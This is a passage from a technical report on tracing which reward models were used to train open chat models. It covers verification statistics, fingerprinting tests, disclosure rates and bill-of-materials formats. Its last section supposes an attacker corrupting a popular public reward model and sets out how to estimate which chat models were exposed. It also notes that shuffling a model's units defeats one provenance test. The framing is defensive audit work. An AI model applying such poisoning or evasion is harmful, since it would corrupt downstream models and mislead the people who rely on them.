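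### Confidence scores, date checks and human review

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a comparable system for datasets. They started from 83 popular post-training datasets and traced their sources, producing a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links. One agent finds the documents that a dataset's README points to, others summarise them and extract the source datasets, and the last merges duplicates and matches informal names to repositories. The agents use models from OpenAI and Google, chosen for accuracy, speed or cost.

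The system adds three safeguards that would also be useful in a reward-model trace. It gives each link a confidence value based on how strongly the text supports the link and how credible the source is. People review the low-confidence links. The system dates each dataset by its Hugging Face timestamp or its paper's publication date, whichever is earlier, and deletes any link whose supposed source came out later than the dataset built from it.

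Each safeguard has a weakness. An agent can give a wrong link high confidence, and a reviewer who sees only the low-confidence links will miss it. Li and colleagues don't report what share of the links are correct. The date check can fail when a date is wrong. Their results list September 2021 as the date of FineWeb, a large collection of web text released in 2024. With that date, the check would delete a true link from FineWeb to a source released in 2023, and would accept an impossible claim that a 2022 dataset was built from FineWeb.

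For reward models, flagging a suspicious date is safer than deleting the link. NVIDIA published the Nemotron-3-Super GenRM in the same month as the chat model it had already helped to train. If NVIDIA had published the reward model a month later, an automatic date check would have removed a true link.

The system would rarely find a reward model on its own, because none of its five relation types covers scoring. They cover rewriting questions, writing new reasoning for them, generating new examples, combining sources and including a source directly. If a document is vague, the agent may fall back on "Direct Inclusion". The system also strips metadata headers and code blocks from READMEs before extraction, and a code block may be the only place where a README gives the scorer's full name. An analyst could use the system to list a dataset's ancestors, then look for scorers in each ancestor's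 documents.

Li and colleagues also tested some of their links against the data. According to their graph, two sources of the training dataset Caco-1.3M contained problems from the benchmark Omni-MATH. They then found exact matches for 1,672 of the benchmark's 4,406 problems (38%) in Caco-1.3M, although the dataset's developers had not added the benchmark directly. Such matches are stronger evidence than a second reading of the same documents, because they don't depend on what anyone wrote about the dataset. The equivalent for a reward model is the rescoring test described earlier.

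### Checking a reward-model trace

The following checks apply whether an agent or a person made the trace.

1. Choose the links to check. A reward-model trace often has only a few dozen, and then it makes sense to check them all. In a larger one, check every link that would mark a chat model as exposed, plus a random sample of the rest. Draw the sample separately from cards, reports and code, since the errors may differ. Include some links with high confidence, and some models recorded as silent.
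2. Reopen the cited passage in the original document, not the agent's excerpt. Read the text around it, which may show that the passage describes a baseline or an abandoned experiment.
3. Confirm the version at both ends. For the reward model, this means the repository and, if possible, the revision. For the chat model, it means the size, the release and the training stage. If the passage supports only a family name, move the claim up to that level.
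4. Confirm the role. The passage must show that the scores affected training, so "scored with" is not enough.
5. Have a second reader classify a subset without seeing the first set of answers. If the second reader is an AI model, use one from a different family.

A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about the error rate. If an analyst checks 60 randomly chosen links and finds three wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 14%. If the analyst finds no errors in $n$ links, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so finding no errors in 100 links is consistent with an error rate of up to 3%.

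Agreement between two readers can also look better than it is, because some of it happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of links on which the readers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two readers sort 50 links into "used in training" and "not used in training". They agree on 44, or 88%, and each puts 39 links in the first group. They would agree on about 66% by chance, so kappa is 0.65, which is fairly good but leaves room for doubt. The six disputed links deserve more attention than kappa, since they probably involve wording that the agent misread elsewhere too.

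These checks find false links but not missing ones. To estimate how many are missing, a person can trace some of the same chat models without seeing the agent's results. If the agent finds $a$ correct links, the person finds $b$, and $m$ appear in both lists, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

With 40 links from the agent, 25 from the person and 20 in common, the estimated total is 50. The two lists together contain 45, so about five are probably missing. Adhikesaven and colleagues pooled the links from ModSleuth and the baselines before verification, so they could have made a rough version of this estimate, but they don't report the overlap.

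The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every link is equally easy to find. In practice, both searches tend to find the prominent links and overlook the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also covers only links that the developers documented somewhere, because neither search can find a reward model they never disclosed.

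## What can be inferred when nothing is disclosed

When a chat model's documentation doesn't name a reward model, an analyst can examine the chat model itself. Researchers have good tests for whether two models derive from the same model, and promising ones for whether a model was trained on another model's output. No published test appears to identify the specific reward-model checkpoint used to train a chat model, but evidence from the chat model can still narrow the list of candidates or cast doubt on a developer's claim.

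### Tests for a shared parent

Training normally starts from random weights, and traces of those starting values survive a lot of later training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used these traces to test whether two models had a common starting point. Each layer of a network has thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. Unit 17 in one model usually resembles unit 17 in another if one model is a fine-tune of the other, but any resemblance is due to chance if the two started from separate random weights. The test matches the most similar units across the two models, then measures how closely the matching follows the original order. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the result converts to an exact p-value.

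The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. One of the models, Llemma, is a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). Deliberately shuffling a model's units defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that realigns the units first. The second version doesn't give an exact p-value, but it works across different architectures.

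Neither version of the test helps identify which reward model a developer used. Skywork's first 8B reward model would test as related to every chat model built on the same Llama parent, even if the chat model's developers never used it. Rufus-Air started from a GLM model and its reward model from a Qwen model, so the two should test as independent, although Amazon documented the link between them. Zhu and colleagues count even a model trained on another model's outputs as independent of that model.

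*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) presents a test for whether one language model descends from another that doesn't require the weights. Language models memorize recent training examples better than old ones. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to a base model's training examples the later they came in training, it probably descends from that base model. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of the Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 0.00000001 in all but six cases. The method needs the base model's training data in its original order, which few developers publish. It also usually can't be applied to a reward model's training data, because a chat model trained by reinforcement learning receives the reward model's scores, not the data behind them.

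### Cisco's comparison of Nemotron and Qwen

The networking company Cisco has released a toolkit that compares models' weights. According to Cisco, it combines five signals, such as the geometry of the word embeddings and the values in the normalisation layers, into one score. It misclassified four of 111 test pairs, all involving drastic changes such as cutting a 12-layer model to four layers. The score excludes tokenizers, the components that split text into pieces, because unrelated models often share one.

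*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this toolkit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Their documentation shows which started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, which from Meta's Llama and which from NVIDIA's own. The paper also used a behavioural fingerprint from another company, VAIL. The fingerprint summarises how each model maps the same fixed input to predictions.

For each Nemotron model, the team found its nearest neighbours in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. The weight comparison used the closest 15 of 184 models, and the behavioural comparison the closest 100 of 1,159.

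| Starting weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods recovered the order that the team had predicted, with p-values of 0.00001 for weights and 0.00002 for behaviour. That order holds for group averages, but individual models varied a lot. By weights, the Qwen share ran from 7% to 33% among both the Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own. By behaviour, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours. A single model's score in this study would therefore be poor evidence of its parent.

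The middle row is the most relevant to reward models. NVIDIA's own models had about as many Qwen neighbours as expected by chance when compared by weights, but more when compared by behaviour. One of them is Nemotron 3 Nano, whose reward model NVIDIA built on Qwen3. That reward model could explain the resemblance, but so could the synthetic training data NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write. Chang and colleagues list reward models as one of many possible causes, along with shared data, teachers and tokenizers, and they can't rule out differences between the catalogues.

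The study could detect an association between groups of models and their documented starting weights, but it could not establish which model came from which or separate a teacher's influence from a reward model's. Cisco's definition of provenance would not cover a reward model, because it requires a chain of weight derivation, which includes formal distillation (training one model to reproduce another's behaviour).

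### Why a reward model leaves a fainter trace

A fine-tune starts with its parent's weights, and a distilled model copies its teacher's writing. A reward model contributes neither.

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib et al., 2025) found that a distilled model picks up its teacher's grammatical patterns, although overlap in short word sequences was an unreliable sign of the teacher. A reward model that outputs only a number has no grammar to copy, so the most successful tests for identifying teachers can't be used to trace it.

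Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, come closest to what a reward-model trace needs. They compare the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint from the same line. For each candidate teacher, they measure how much more probable the teacher's responses became between the two:

$$f = \log p_{\text{suspect}} - \log p_{\text{earlier}}$$

averaged over the tokens in each response. In controlled experiments with 19 distilled models and four candidate teachers, the highest average or a related ranking rule always picked the right teacher. Without the earlier checkpoint, raw probability never picked the right one when the teacher was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. The method was also nearly perfect on real models with a single known teacher. None of the candidates was a reward model, and the tests covered only models whose last training stage was imitation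 of one teacher.

Reward models also tend to share preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, three of them from the second Skywork generation. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, so overconfidence in a chat model is consistent with training on any of them. Length preferences varied more. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. This difference might distinguish an old reward model from a new one, but probably not two Skywork models with the same training data.

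Further training makes any trace of the reward model harder to detect. A developer may add a length penalty, mix in rewards from unit tests, or follow the preference stage with another round of instruction training.

### Recovering a reward from behaviour

In theory, a chat model does retain information about its reward. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training reached the ideal solution to that problem, the result would satisfy

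$$\beta\,\big(\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{start}}\big) = r(x,y) - c(x)$$

The left side is the quantity $s$ from the DPO formula, $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $c$ depends only on the prompt. An analyst with both checkpoints could therefore work out how the reward model ranked different responses to one prompt, but could not compare its scores across prompts. The recovered ranking is approximate because real training does not fully reach the ideal.

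Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward this way, using responses from two small chat models before and after training with a known reward model that penalised toxic text. The reward recovered from the larger chat model classified 88.5% of examples correctly, slightly more than the real reward model did. The method therefore looks useful for learning what the training encouraged, but less useful for identifying a reward model checkpoint, because it seems to have recovered the general goal without the original's particular mistakes.

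In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained five chat models starting from Llama-2-7B, each with a different known reward model, including ArmoRM and UltraRM. For each chat model, they trained a new network to pick out its response from a set that included four responses from the starting model. After about 50,000 such comparisons, the network's scores served as the reconstructed reward. Its rank correlation with the true reward model ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89 for UltraRM, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of response pairs.

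These results don't show that the method can tell the five apart, because Beigi and colleagues compared each reconstruction only with the reward model that had trained the chat model. A reconstruction of ArmoRM might agree almost as well with UltraRM. They also say they don't need to recover the exact reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour.

A better test would use only the pairs that two candidates rank in opposite ways. If the reconstruction matched the true reward model on 84% of those as well, that would be convincing evidence of which candidate was used. The real figure is probably lower, because reward models tend to disagree on close calls, where a reconstruction is also most likely to be wrong. The two *SimPO* versions described earlier would be a good first case because they used different reward models.

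Often the practical obstacle is that the developers didn't release the checkpoint from just before preference training. The analyst then has to use an earlier one, and the difference includes everything the model learned from instruction data. The formula also gives a result when no reward model was used. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to pairs of Llama and Gemma models, where neither model was trained from the other, and still obtained a usable "reward".

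### Preference data and characteristic biases

Membership tests check whether a particular example was in a model's training data, usually by measuring whether the model gives it an unexpectedly high probability. They suit DPO better than reinforcement learning. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO does, which should make that data easier to detect. A positive result would identify training examples but not the reward model that labelled them, and the argument does not cover how to distinguish between candidate reward models.

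When a dataset has several sets of labels, an analyst could also test which set a model was trained on. For example, it is an open question whether SmolLM2-Instruct's UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4 or a reward model. The analyst could take pairs on which the two sets of labels disagree and compute $s$ for both responses. A DPO model should usually give the higher value to the response marked as chosen in its own training data. This test is a proposal without published results, and it requires the checkpoint from before DPO.

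A distinctive bias could also help identify a reward model. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a reward model preferred responses containing the word "AI" in 76.9% of test pairs, and a DPO model's $s$ values showed the same preference in 74.4%. Four outside reward models, including a Skywork one, showed the opposite preference, so the bias would distinguish the first reward model from those four. But the DPO model presumably learned the bias from the same preference data, so a matching bias can indicate shared data rather than the use of a particular reward model.

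Ordinary biases are less distinctive. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The difference appeared even between reward models with the same developer and preference data. This bias might narrow a trace to a model family. However, Llama and Gemma chat models have these respective leanings before any reward model is involved, so a Llama chat model that favours words about freedom may have got that bias from its base model. The team also didn't train any chat models with the ten reward models, so it is unknown how much of the bias such training passes on.

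A reward model's publisher could plant a mark. *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a watermark detector as the reward model, so the chat model learns to write text that the detector recognises. This can't help with existing cases because, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out, nobody can add a watermark to a model that is already out.

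### Filling in missing metadata

Software can also guess missing fields on a model's page. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system for this, based on 317,133 language models from Hugging Face. Its "semantic fingerprint" combines a model's tags with the names of the settings in `config.json`, the file that describes the network's structure. Classifiers then predict the model's licence, reuse method, task, model type and training library.

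The reported accuracy is 97.7% for model type and 91.3% for task. "Model type" means an architecture such as GPT-2, which can largely be read from the structure file. Neither figure concerns reward models. Two chat models trained from the same parent with different reward models would normally have identical structure files, so this fingerprint couldn't distinguish them.

The system is more useful after a trace has found an exposed chat model. It predicts whether a derived model is a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy, and it raised the number of traceable chains of such steps from 31,795 to 131,788. It only labels parent-child links already on record, so it doesn't find missing parents.

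### How to use the evidence

| Result | Reasonable use |
|---|---|
| Weights match a known base model | Read the parent's documents; reject a claim of training from scratch |
| Recovered ranking fits one candidate better than others | Put that candidate first when searching code and logs or asking the developers |
| Recovered ranking fits the named reward model no better than chance | Question the claim, after checking that the starting checkpoint was right |
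| Chat model shares a bias with a reward-model family | Treat as a weak lead; check whether the chat model's parent has it too |

Even fairly strong evidence may leave a candidate unlikely. Suppose ten reward models are equally plausible, and a test result is three times as likely under one of them as under any other. That candidate's probability rises from 10% to only 25%. The true reward model may also be missing from the list, especially if the developers built their own. In that case, a test that always picks the best match will pick a wrong one.

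The analyst should leave the chat model's reward model recorded as undisclosed and store the test result beside that entry, along with the candidates compared and the starting checkpoint used. A poor match does not rule out exposure to a corrupted checkpoint, because later training could have hidden the trace.

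## How often open chat models leave the reward model unnamed

Nobody appears to have published a count of the open chat models whose documentation names their reward model. Several organisations rate models or developers for openness, but on related measures, such as whether a developer shares its fine-tuning data. An analyst who wants the disclosure rate (of the chat models trained with a reward model, the share whose documentation names it) will have to measure it.

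### The closest published measures

*Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), one of the oldest relevant surveys, compared 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features, including "RLHF data" and "RLHF weights". At best half of the projects shared data from the reinforcement learning step. "RLHF weights" probably means the weights of the finished chat model rather than the reward model, since the matching criterion in the project's successor, the European Open Source AI Index, covers the weights of "the model that the end user interacts with".

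The current version of the index, updated on 27 August 2026, lists about 120 model families. Its criterion for fine-tuning data is called "End User Model Data". The site gives a score for each family but no overall share, so an analyst has to download the scores, remove models that aren't chat models, such as BERT and the speech transcription model Whisper, and count how many of the rest have a full or partial mark.

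The index would be only a loose guide to how often developers leave the reward model unnamed. According to *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), it accepts any one of four kinds of disclosure: a list of data sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A reward model would most likely appear in the filtering method, but a developer can pass with only a list of sources. A developer can also name its reward model in a report while keeping all its data private.

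Companies seem to have become less transparent overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall probably comes from a harder test, since the 2025 index kept only nine indicators unchanged and introduced 55 new ones. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

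Several of the 100 indicators concern post-training. They cover the stages of development, the objective of each stage, the capabilities that the company optimised for, the safety measures it added, and the models that its own model derives from. None requires a company to name the reward model. A company could probably satisfy the indicator on objectives by writing that one stage maximised a reward model's score, without saying whose reward model it was.

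*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the same indicators to the pretraining of 41 releases, and deliberately excluded preference optimization and reinforcement learning. All 41 releases disclosed their training stages, but only one of the 27 open-weight releases met the requirement for naming public datasets. The same pattern may hold for post-training, in which case many reports would describe a reinforcement learning stage without naming the reward model.

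Other measures are further from the question:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none ships the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.
- Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* scores access to pretraining and post-training data separately, from 0 to 3, and then averages them. A developer who shares all its pretraining data and nothing about post-training gets 1.5.
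- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checks 100 model cards for 11 kinds of information, none of them specific to reward models.

### Calculating a disclosure rate

The analyst must first define the population, because "open chat models" could mean a few dozen well-known releases or a vast number of uploads. A usable definition specifies the hosting site, the release dates, any minimum number of downloads, and a rule for copies, such as "chat models first published on Hugging Face between January and June 2026, excluding quantized copies". The analyst then draws a random sample, traces each model, and records which of the five outcomes described earlier applies.

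The silent models need splitting into two groups. Some have documents that mention a reward model without identifying it. Others have documents that leave open whether there was one. The rate is then

$$D = \frac{E}{E + F + H + U + qW}$$

where $E$ is the number of models whose documents name an exact checkpoint, $F$ the number with only a family name, $H$ the number with an unreleased in-house reward model, $U$ the number that mention an unidentified reward model, and $W$ the number that leave the question open. The unknown $q$ is the share of that last group that did use a reward model.

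Here is an invented sample of 200 chat models:

| Outcome | Models | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint named | 24 | Yes |
| Family only named | 10 | Yes |
| Unreleased in-house reward model | 16 | Yes |
| Silent, but the documents mention a reward model | 30 | Yes |
| Silent, and the documents leave its use open | 60 | Only those that used one |
| Another signal, or no reward model | 60 | No |

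If none of the 60 uncertain models used a reward model, the rate is 24/80, or 30%. If all of them did, it is 24/140, or 17%. A 95% confidence interval for each figure comes from Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $\hat p$ the observed rate, $n$ the denominator and $z = 1.96$. The intervals are 21% to 41% for the higher rate and 12% to 24% for the lower. Without more evidence about the uncertain models, the analyst can say only that the rate is probably somewhere between 12% and 41%.

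A bigger sample wouldn't narrow the range much, because most of it comes from not knowing $q$. With 2,000 models in the same proportions, the range would still run from about 15% to 33%. Asking developers is a better use of time. If the analyst contacted the developers of 20 randomly chosen uncertain models, and ten said they had used a reward model, the estimates would be about 0.5 for $q$ and 22% for the rate. Both would have sampling error, and developers who don't reply may differ from those who do.

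Dropping all the uncertain models biases the rate upwards. Documents are usually the only way to know that a developer used a reward model, so the remaining models are those whose developers disclosed something about it.

The opposite mistake is to divide by all 200 models, which gives 12%. That would count LLM-jp-4, for instance, as failing to name its reward model, although its developers never used one. But the analyst needs to trace a model's data before excluding it. The analyst could easily misplace SmolLM2-Instruct in the bottom row of the table, because ArmoRM only filtered its instruction data.

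Publishing the counts behind the rate also lets readers apply their own definition of disclosure. A reader who mainly wants to know whether a public checkpoint was involved might count family names and in-house models as disclosure too. Under that looser definition, the rate in this sample would be between 36% and 63%.

The measured disclosure rate can depend heavily on which documents the analyst reads. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how well 26 code-writing models document ethical matters such as data consent and energy use. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 from model cards alone and 2.82 once the team followed the cards' references to papers and other documents. Among large changes between releases, the cards alone showed 14 falls in disclosure and 7 rises, while the fuller set of documents showed 7 falls and 16 rises. Two disclosure rates for reward models are therefore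 comparable only if the analysts searched the same kinds of document.

Studies of change over time also need a rule for when a new release gets credit for earlier documentation. Islam and Zaman gave credit only if the developers stated that the earlier details still applied. The same rule makes sense for reward models, since NVIDIA switched to a newer one between Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super.

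The confidence interval assumes that the sampled models are independent, which often isn't true. A developer who uploads thirty fine-tunes with the same model card has made only one decision about disclosure. The analyst can allow for this by resampling by developer rather than by model when calculating the interval, or by including only one model from each developer.

### Popular models, all uploads or downloads

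The rate also depends on whether each model counts equally. Suppose there are 1,000 chat models, all trained with reward models. The 50 most popular account for 90% of downloads, and 40% of them name the reward model. Only 5% of the other 950 do. If downloads are spread evenly within each group, the three rates are:

| Unit | Disclosure rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Popular models | 40% | What do the leading developers do? |
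| All uploads | 7% | How likely is a trace of a random model to succeed? |
| Downloads | 37% | For how much of the downloading is the reward model known? |

Less popular models have thinner documentation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) reports that 993 of the top 1,000 models had a card, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for about two-thirds of all models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites an earlier study that graded cards from 0 to 5, in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the bottom 1,000. These figures cover every kind of model, and an excellent card may not name a reward model, so they indicate that less popular chat models name their reward models less often but not how large the difference is.

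Even when a model has a card, the card may contain little detail. Laufer and colleagues put the median length at about 238 words, including everything from the licence to the sample code.

Counting uploads also distorts the rate, because some models have dozens of copies. If a model's card doesn't name the reward model and neither do the cards of its 50 quantized copies, one training run adds 51 unnamed entries. Copies of a well-documented model make the rate too low, since their cards often repeat the original's text. Counting training runs instead of repositories avoids both problems.

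A rate weighted by downloads can depend on very few models. If model $i$ has a share $w_i$ of downloads, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one model in a sample of 100 has half the downloads and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective sample size for a download-weighted rate is about four. If that one model's developer edited its card to name the reward model, the rate would rise by 50 percentage points. To estimate such a rate, it is therefore best to trace all the most downloaded models and sample only from the rest.

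### Why well-documented releases give too high a rate

Researchers choose releases that they can study, and those are better documented than most. The earlier table of documented cases is an example, since it could include only models that somebody had written enough about to make a trace possible. Of its nine entries that involve a trained reward model, six (67%) identify an exact repository.

The size of the error depends on what the sample leaves out. If well-documented releases make up a share $s$ of the population and have a disclosure rate $a$, and the rest have a rate $b$, the true rate is

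$$s\,a + (1 - s)\,b$$

If 10% of releases are well documented ($s$), and the rate is 67% among those ($a$) and 5% among the rest ($b$), the true rate across all releases is 11%. Studying only the well-documented releases would give 67%, about six times the true rate.

Published audits have this problem to varying degrees. Islam and Zaman normally included a release only if it had an official technical report or paper, which excludes most fine-tunes by individuals. Even within their sample, releases with open data and code averaged 16.07 out of 24 for pretraining disclosure, against 5.19 for those that shared little beyond weights. Every release in the first group scored higher than every release in the second. They note that this is partly by definition, because sharing data and code determined both the groups and some of the scores. Still, a sample of mostly Olmo and similar projects would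 produce very different results from a sample of ordinary open-weight releases.

General transparency scores are not a safe way to correct for this. NVIDIA declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index, which involves 100 questions about a company's business, yet its published documents identify the reward models behind two of the Nemotron 3 models.

### Why developers leave it out

The best-supported explanation for unnamed reward models is that the usual tools don't prompt developers for the name. Model-card headers have no field for a reward model, and automatically generated cards can leave it out, as TRL's did for an online DPO model. In such cases, the omission may not have been deliberate.

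Adding a field for the reward model would help, but developers might not fill it in. Hugging Face model cards have a header field for carbon emissions, but Xu and colleagues found it missing from all 26 cards they checked. Some of the technical papers did give emissions figures.

Developers also have little to gain from keeping careful records. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* says the main shortcomings of model cards include weak incentives to create them and poor support for tracing a model's ancestry. One company that declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report.

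Competition is a plausible reason for leaving a reward model unnamed, but there is little direct evidence for it. The other two explanations that Wan and colleagues quote are that a company didn't consider itself an AI developer, and that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, though such companies scored highest on average. Secrecy would make most sense for an in-house reward model that took a lot of money and human labelling to build. Naming a free public one gives away much less, though it would still reveal something about the training recipe to a rival.

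Some evidence supports worries about licences, but none of it is specific to reward models. In 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues found that the Falcon models, advertised as suitable for commercial use, incorporated data from Baize, whose terms prohibited it. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), which is mainly about pretraining data, describes public-interest teams that either use scarce resources to check copyright opt-outs or risk serious legal liability. A reward model may raise similar questions, because its base model or training data can come with restrictions. A developer who was unsure about those restrictions might prefer not to name the reward model, but no source here documents a case of this.

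Some developers probably don't know that a reward model was involved. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a large mixture may never learn that ArmoRM chose a third of the rows. Blankvoort reports that models are often presented as fully open while important parts of their fine-tuning lineage are obscured, which suggests that later developers often inherit incomplete information. The number of such developers is unknown. The survey suggested above for estimating $q$ could include a question about this, but developers can't report a link they don't know about, so the analyst would still need to trace the data.

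### What current rules and formats would record

No major rule or format requires developers to publish the name and revision of a reward model. This includes the EU's AI Act, two standard formats for software inventories (SPDX and CycloneDX), and *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary classification proposed for open releases.

| Rule or format | Would it capture the reward model? | Would it capture the revision? |
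|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation | Probably its use, perhaps its name; not public | Not required |
| AI Act public summary of training content | Only if the developer chooses to mention it | Not required |
| Model Openness Framework | Often, through the training code | Only if the code or logs include it |
| SPDX | Yes, if the developer adds it | Yes, if the developer adds it |
| CycloneDX | Yes, if the developer adds it | Yes, if the developer adds it |

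Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. As adopted in 2024, the Act lists training methods, key design choices, and the origin and filtering of training data among the required contents. A reward model fits under those headings but isn't listed. Providers give this documentation to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. Most providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless their model poses systemic risk, so the documentation may not exist for many open chat models. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains these exemptions.

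The open-source exemption doesn't cover the public summary of training content, so it is more useful for tracing reward models. The summary has sections for public, private and scraped datasets, user data, synthetic data and data processing, but none for reward models. A developer could still mention one under synthetic data or data processing.

Early summaries are often weakest in the section on synthetic and other data. AIAL's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* grades 64 summaries for transparency and usefulness. Of the 55 with a usefulness score for that section, 22 scored zero. A summary can also earn a good overall grade without naming the reward model. The Apertus summary earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, but AIAL marked the usefulness of its synthetic-data section "N/A", the label for sections that developers left blank as not applicable. Yet the Apertus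 team had trained on responses generated by its own model and scored by the Skywork reward model.

The Model Openness Framework comes closer to requiring developers to name the reward model, at least for releases that meet it in full. White and colleagues divide a release into 17 components. The training code must include any reinforcement learning code, and the preprocessing code may include code for alignment tasks. If the developers publish the scripts they ran, one of them should contain the reward model's repository name. But a general script that takes the name as an option would also seem to qualify, and the name would then be in a launch command or a log. The framework recommends including logs but doesn't require them. Information about a model's lineage is optional, and datasets are required only in the highest of the three classes.

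SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components that went into a piece of software. Both now cover AI models. Either could record a reward model precisely, because a component can have a name, a version and a checksum. Neither SPDX 3.0 nor CycloneDX 1.6 has a dedicated relationship for "supplied the rewards", so the developer has to describe the role in a general-purpose field. In CycloneDX, the entry might look like this:

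```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "group": "Skywork",
  "name": "Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B",
  "version": "<commit hash of the revision>",
  "hashes": [
    {"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<checksum of the weights file>"}
  ],
  "properties": [
    {"name": "example:role", "value": "reward model, alignment stage"}
  ]
}
```

Large models usually come in several weight files, and each file needs its own checksum. The property name is invented. Like a custom model-card field, it would help little in searches until developers agreed on it.

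Software often fills in these records from the model card, so information missing from the card is also missing from the record. Xu and colleagues cite a study that attributed 99.18% of the missing data fields in its generated records to information that was either absent from the card or in a part the software didn't use. They also describe a generator that found the technical paper for an OLMo 2 model but reported the model's energy use as missing, although the paper gave it as 131 MWh. A reward model's entry would be more reliable if the training software wrote it during the run, when it could also look up the revision it loaded.

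## Estimating how far a corrupted reward model would spread

Suppose an attacker alters a popular public reward model, checkpoint X, and nobody notices for several months. A chat model is exposed if its developers trained it with X or with data that X scored. An analyst can usually name a few exposed models quickly, but estimating how many others there are is harder because many developers never say which reward model they used.

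### Building the list

1. Fix the bad revisions and their dates. If the publisher trained X on corrupted data, every revision is bad. If an attacker took over the repository later, only the revisions from that point on are bad. List any copies of X under other names too, and any reward models that developers built on its weights.
2. Collect the documented links from cards, reports, code and logs. For each one, note whether the evidence gives the revision, only the repository name, or only a family that includes X.
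3. Find the datasets that X scored, labelled or filtered, then the chat models that used them. The date that matters is when X did the scoring, which may be well before the dataset's release.
4. Add the fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies of every exposed chat model, using `base_model` records.

The start date rules out many chat models, because a model released before the first bad revision can't have used it unless its developers also made X and had the corrupted weights before publishing them. The end date rules out very few, because training software usually keeps a local copy of a model, and a developer could still be using the bad weights months after the publisher restores the good ones. Datasets that X scored with the bad weights also keep their bad labels until somebody rescores them.

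It helps to save the relevant cards and metadata on the first day. Over 17 weeks in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that an average of 6,190 models were deleted from Hugging Face each week. About 127 of these were base models, and their removal left 528 later models untraceable each week.

The fourth step can make the list much longer. Laufer and colleagues found 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1. Only 18 were direct children, and 13 of those were quantized copies. If IBM had trained the original with X, a single training run would have put 147 repositories on the list. The estimates below therefore count training runs and total the descendants separately.

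The finished list gives a lower bound because every step depends on what developers wrote down. Adhikesaven and colleagues describe their own dependency graphs as a lower bound for the same reason, and report that even the original developers had not known about some of the dependencies. But the bound holds only if the entries are correct. If six chat models are listed as using X, but two of them may have used a clean revision, the strict lower bound is four.

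### Three estimates from the same counts

Here is an invented example. An analyst traces 100 chat models, and every revision of X is corrupt.

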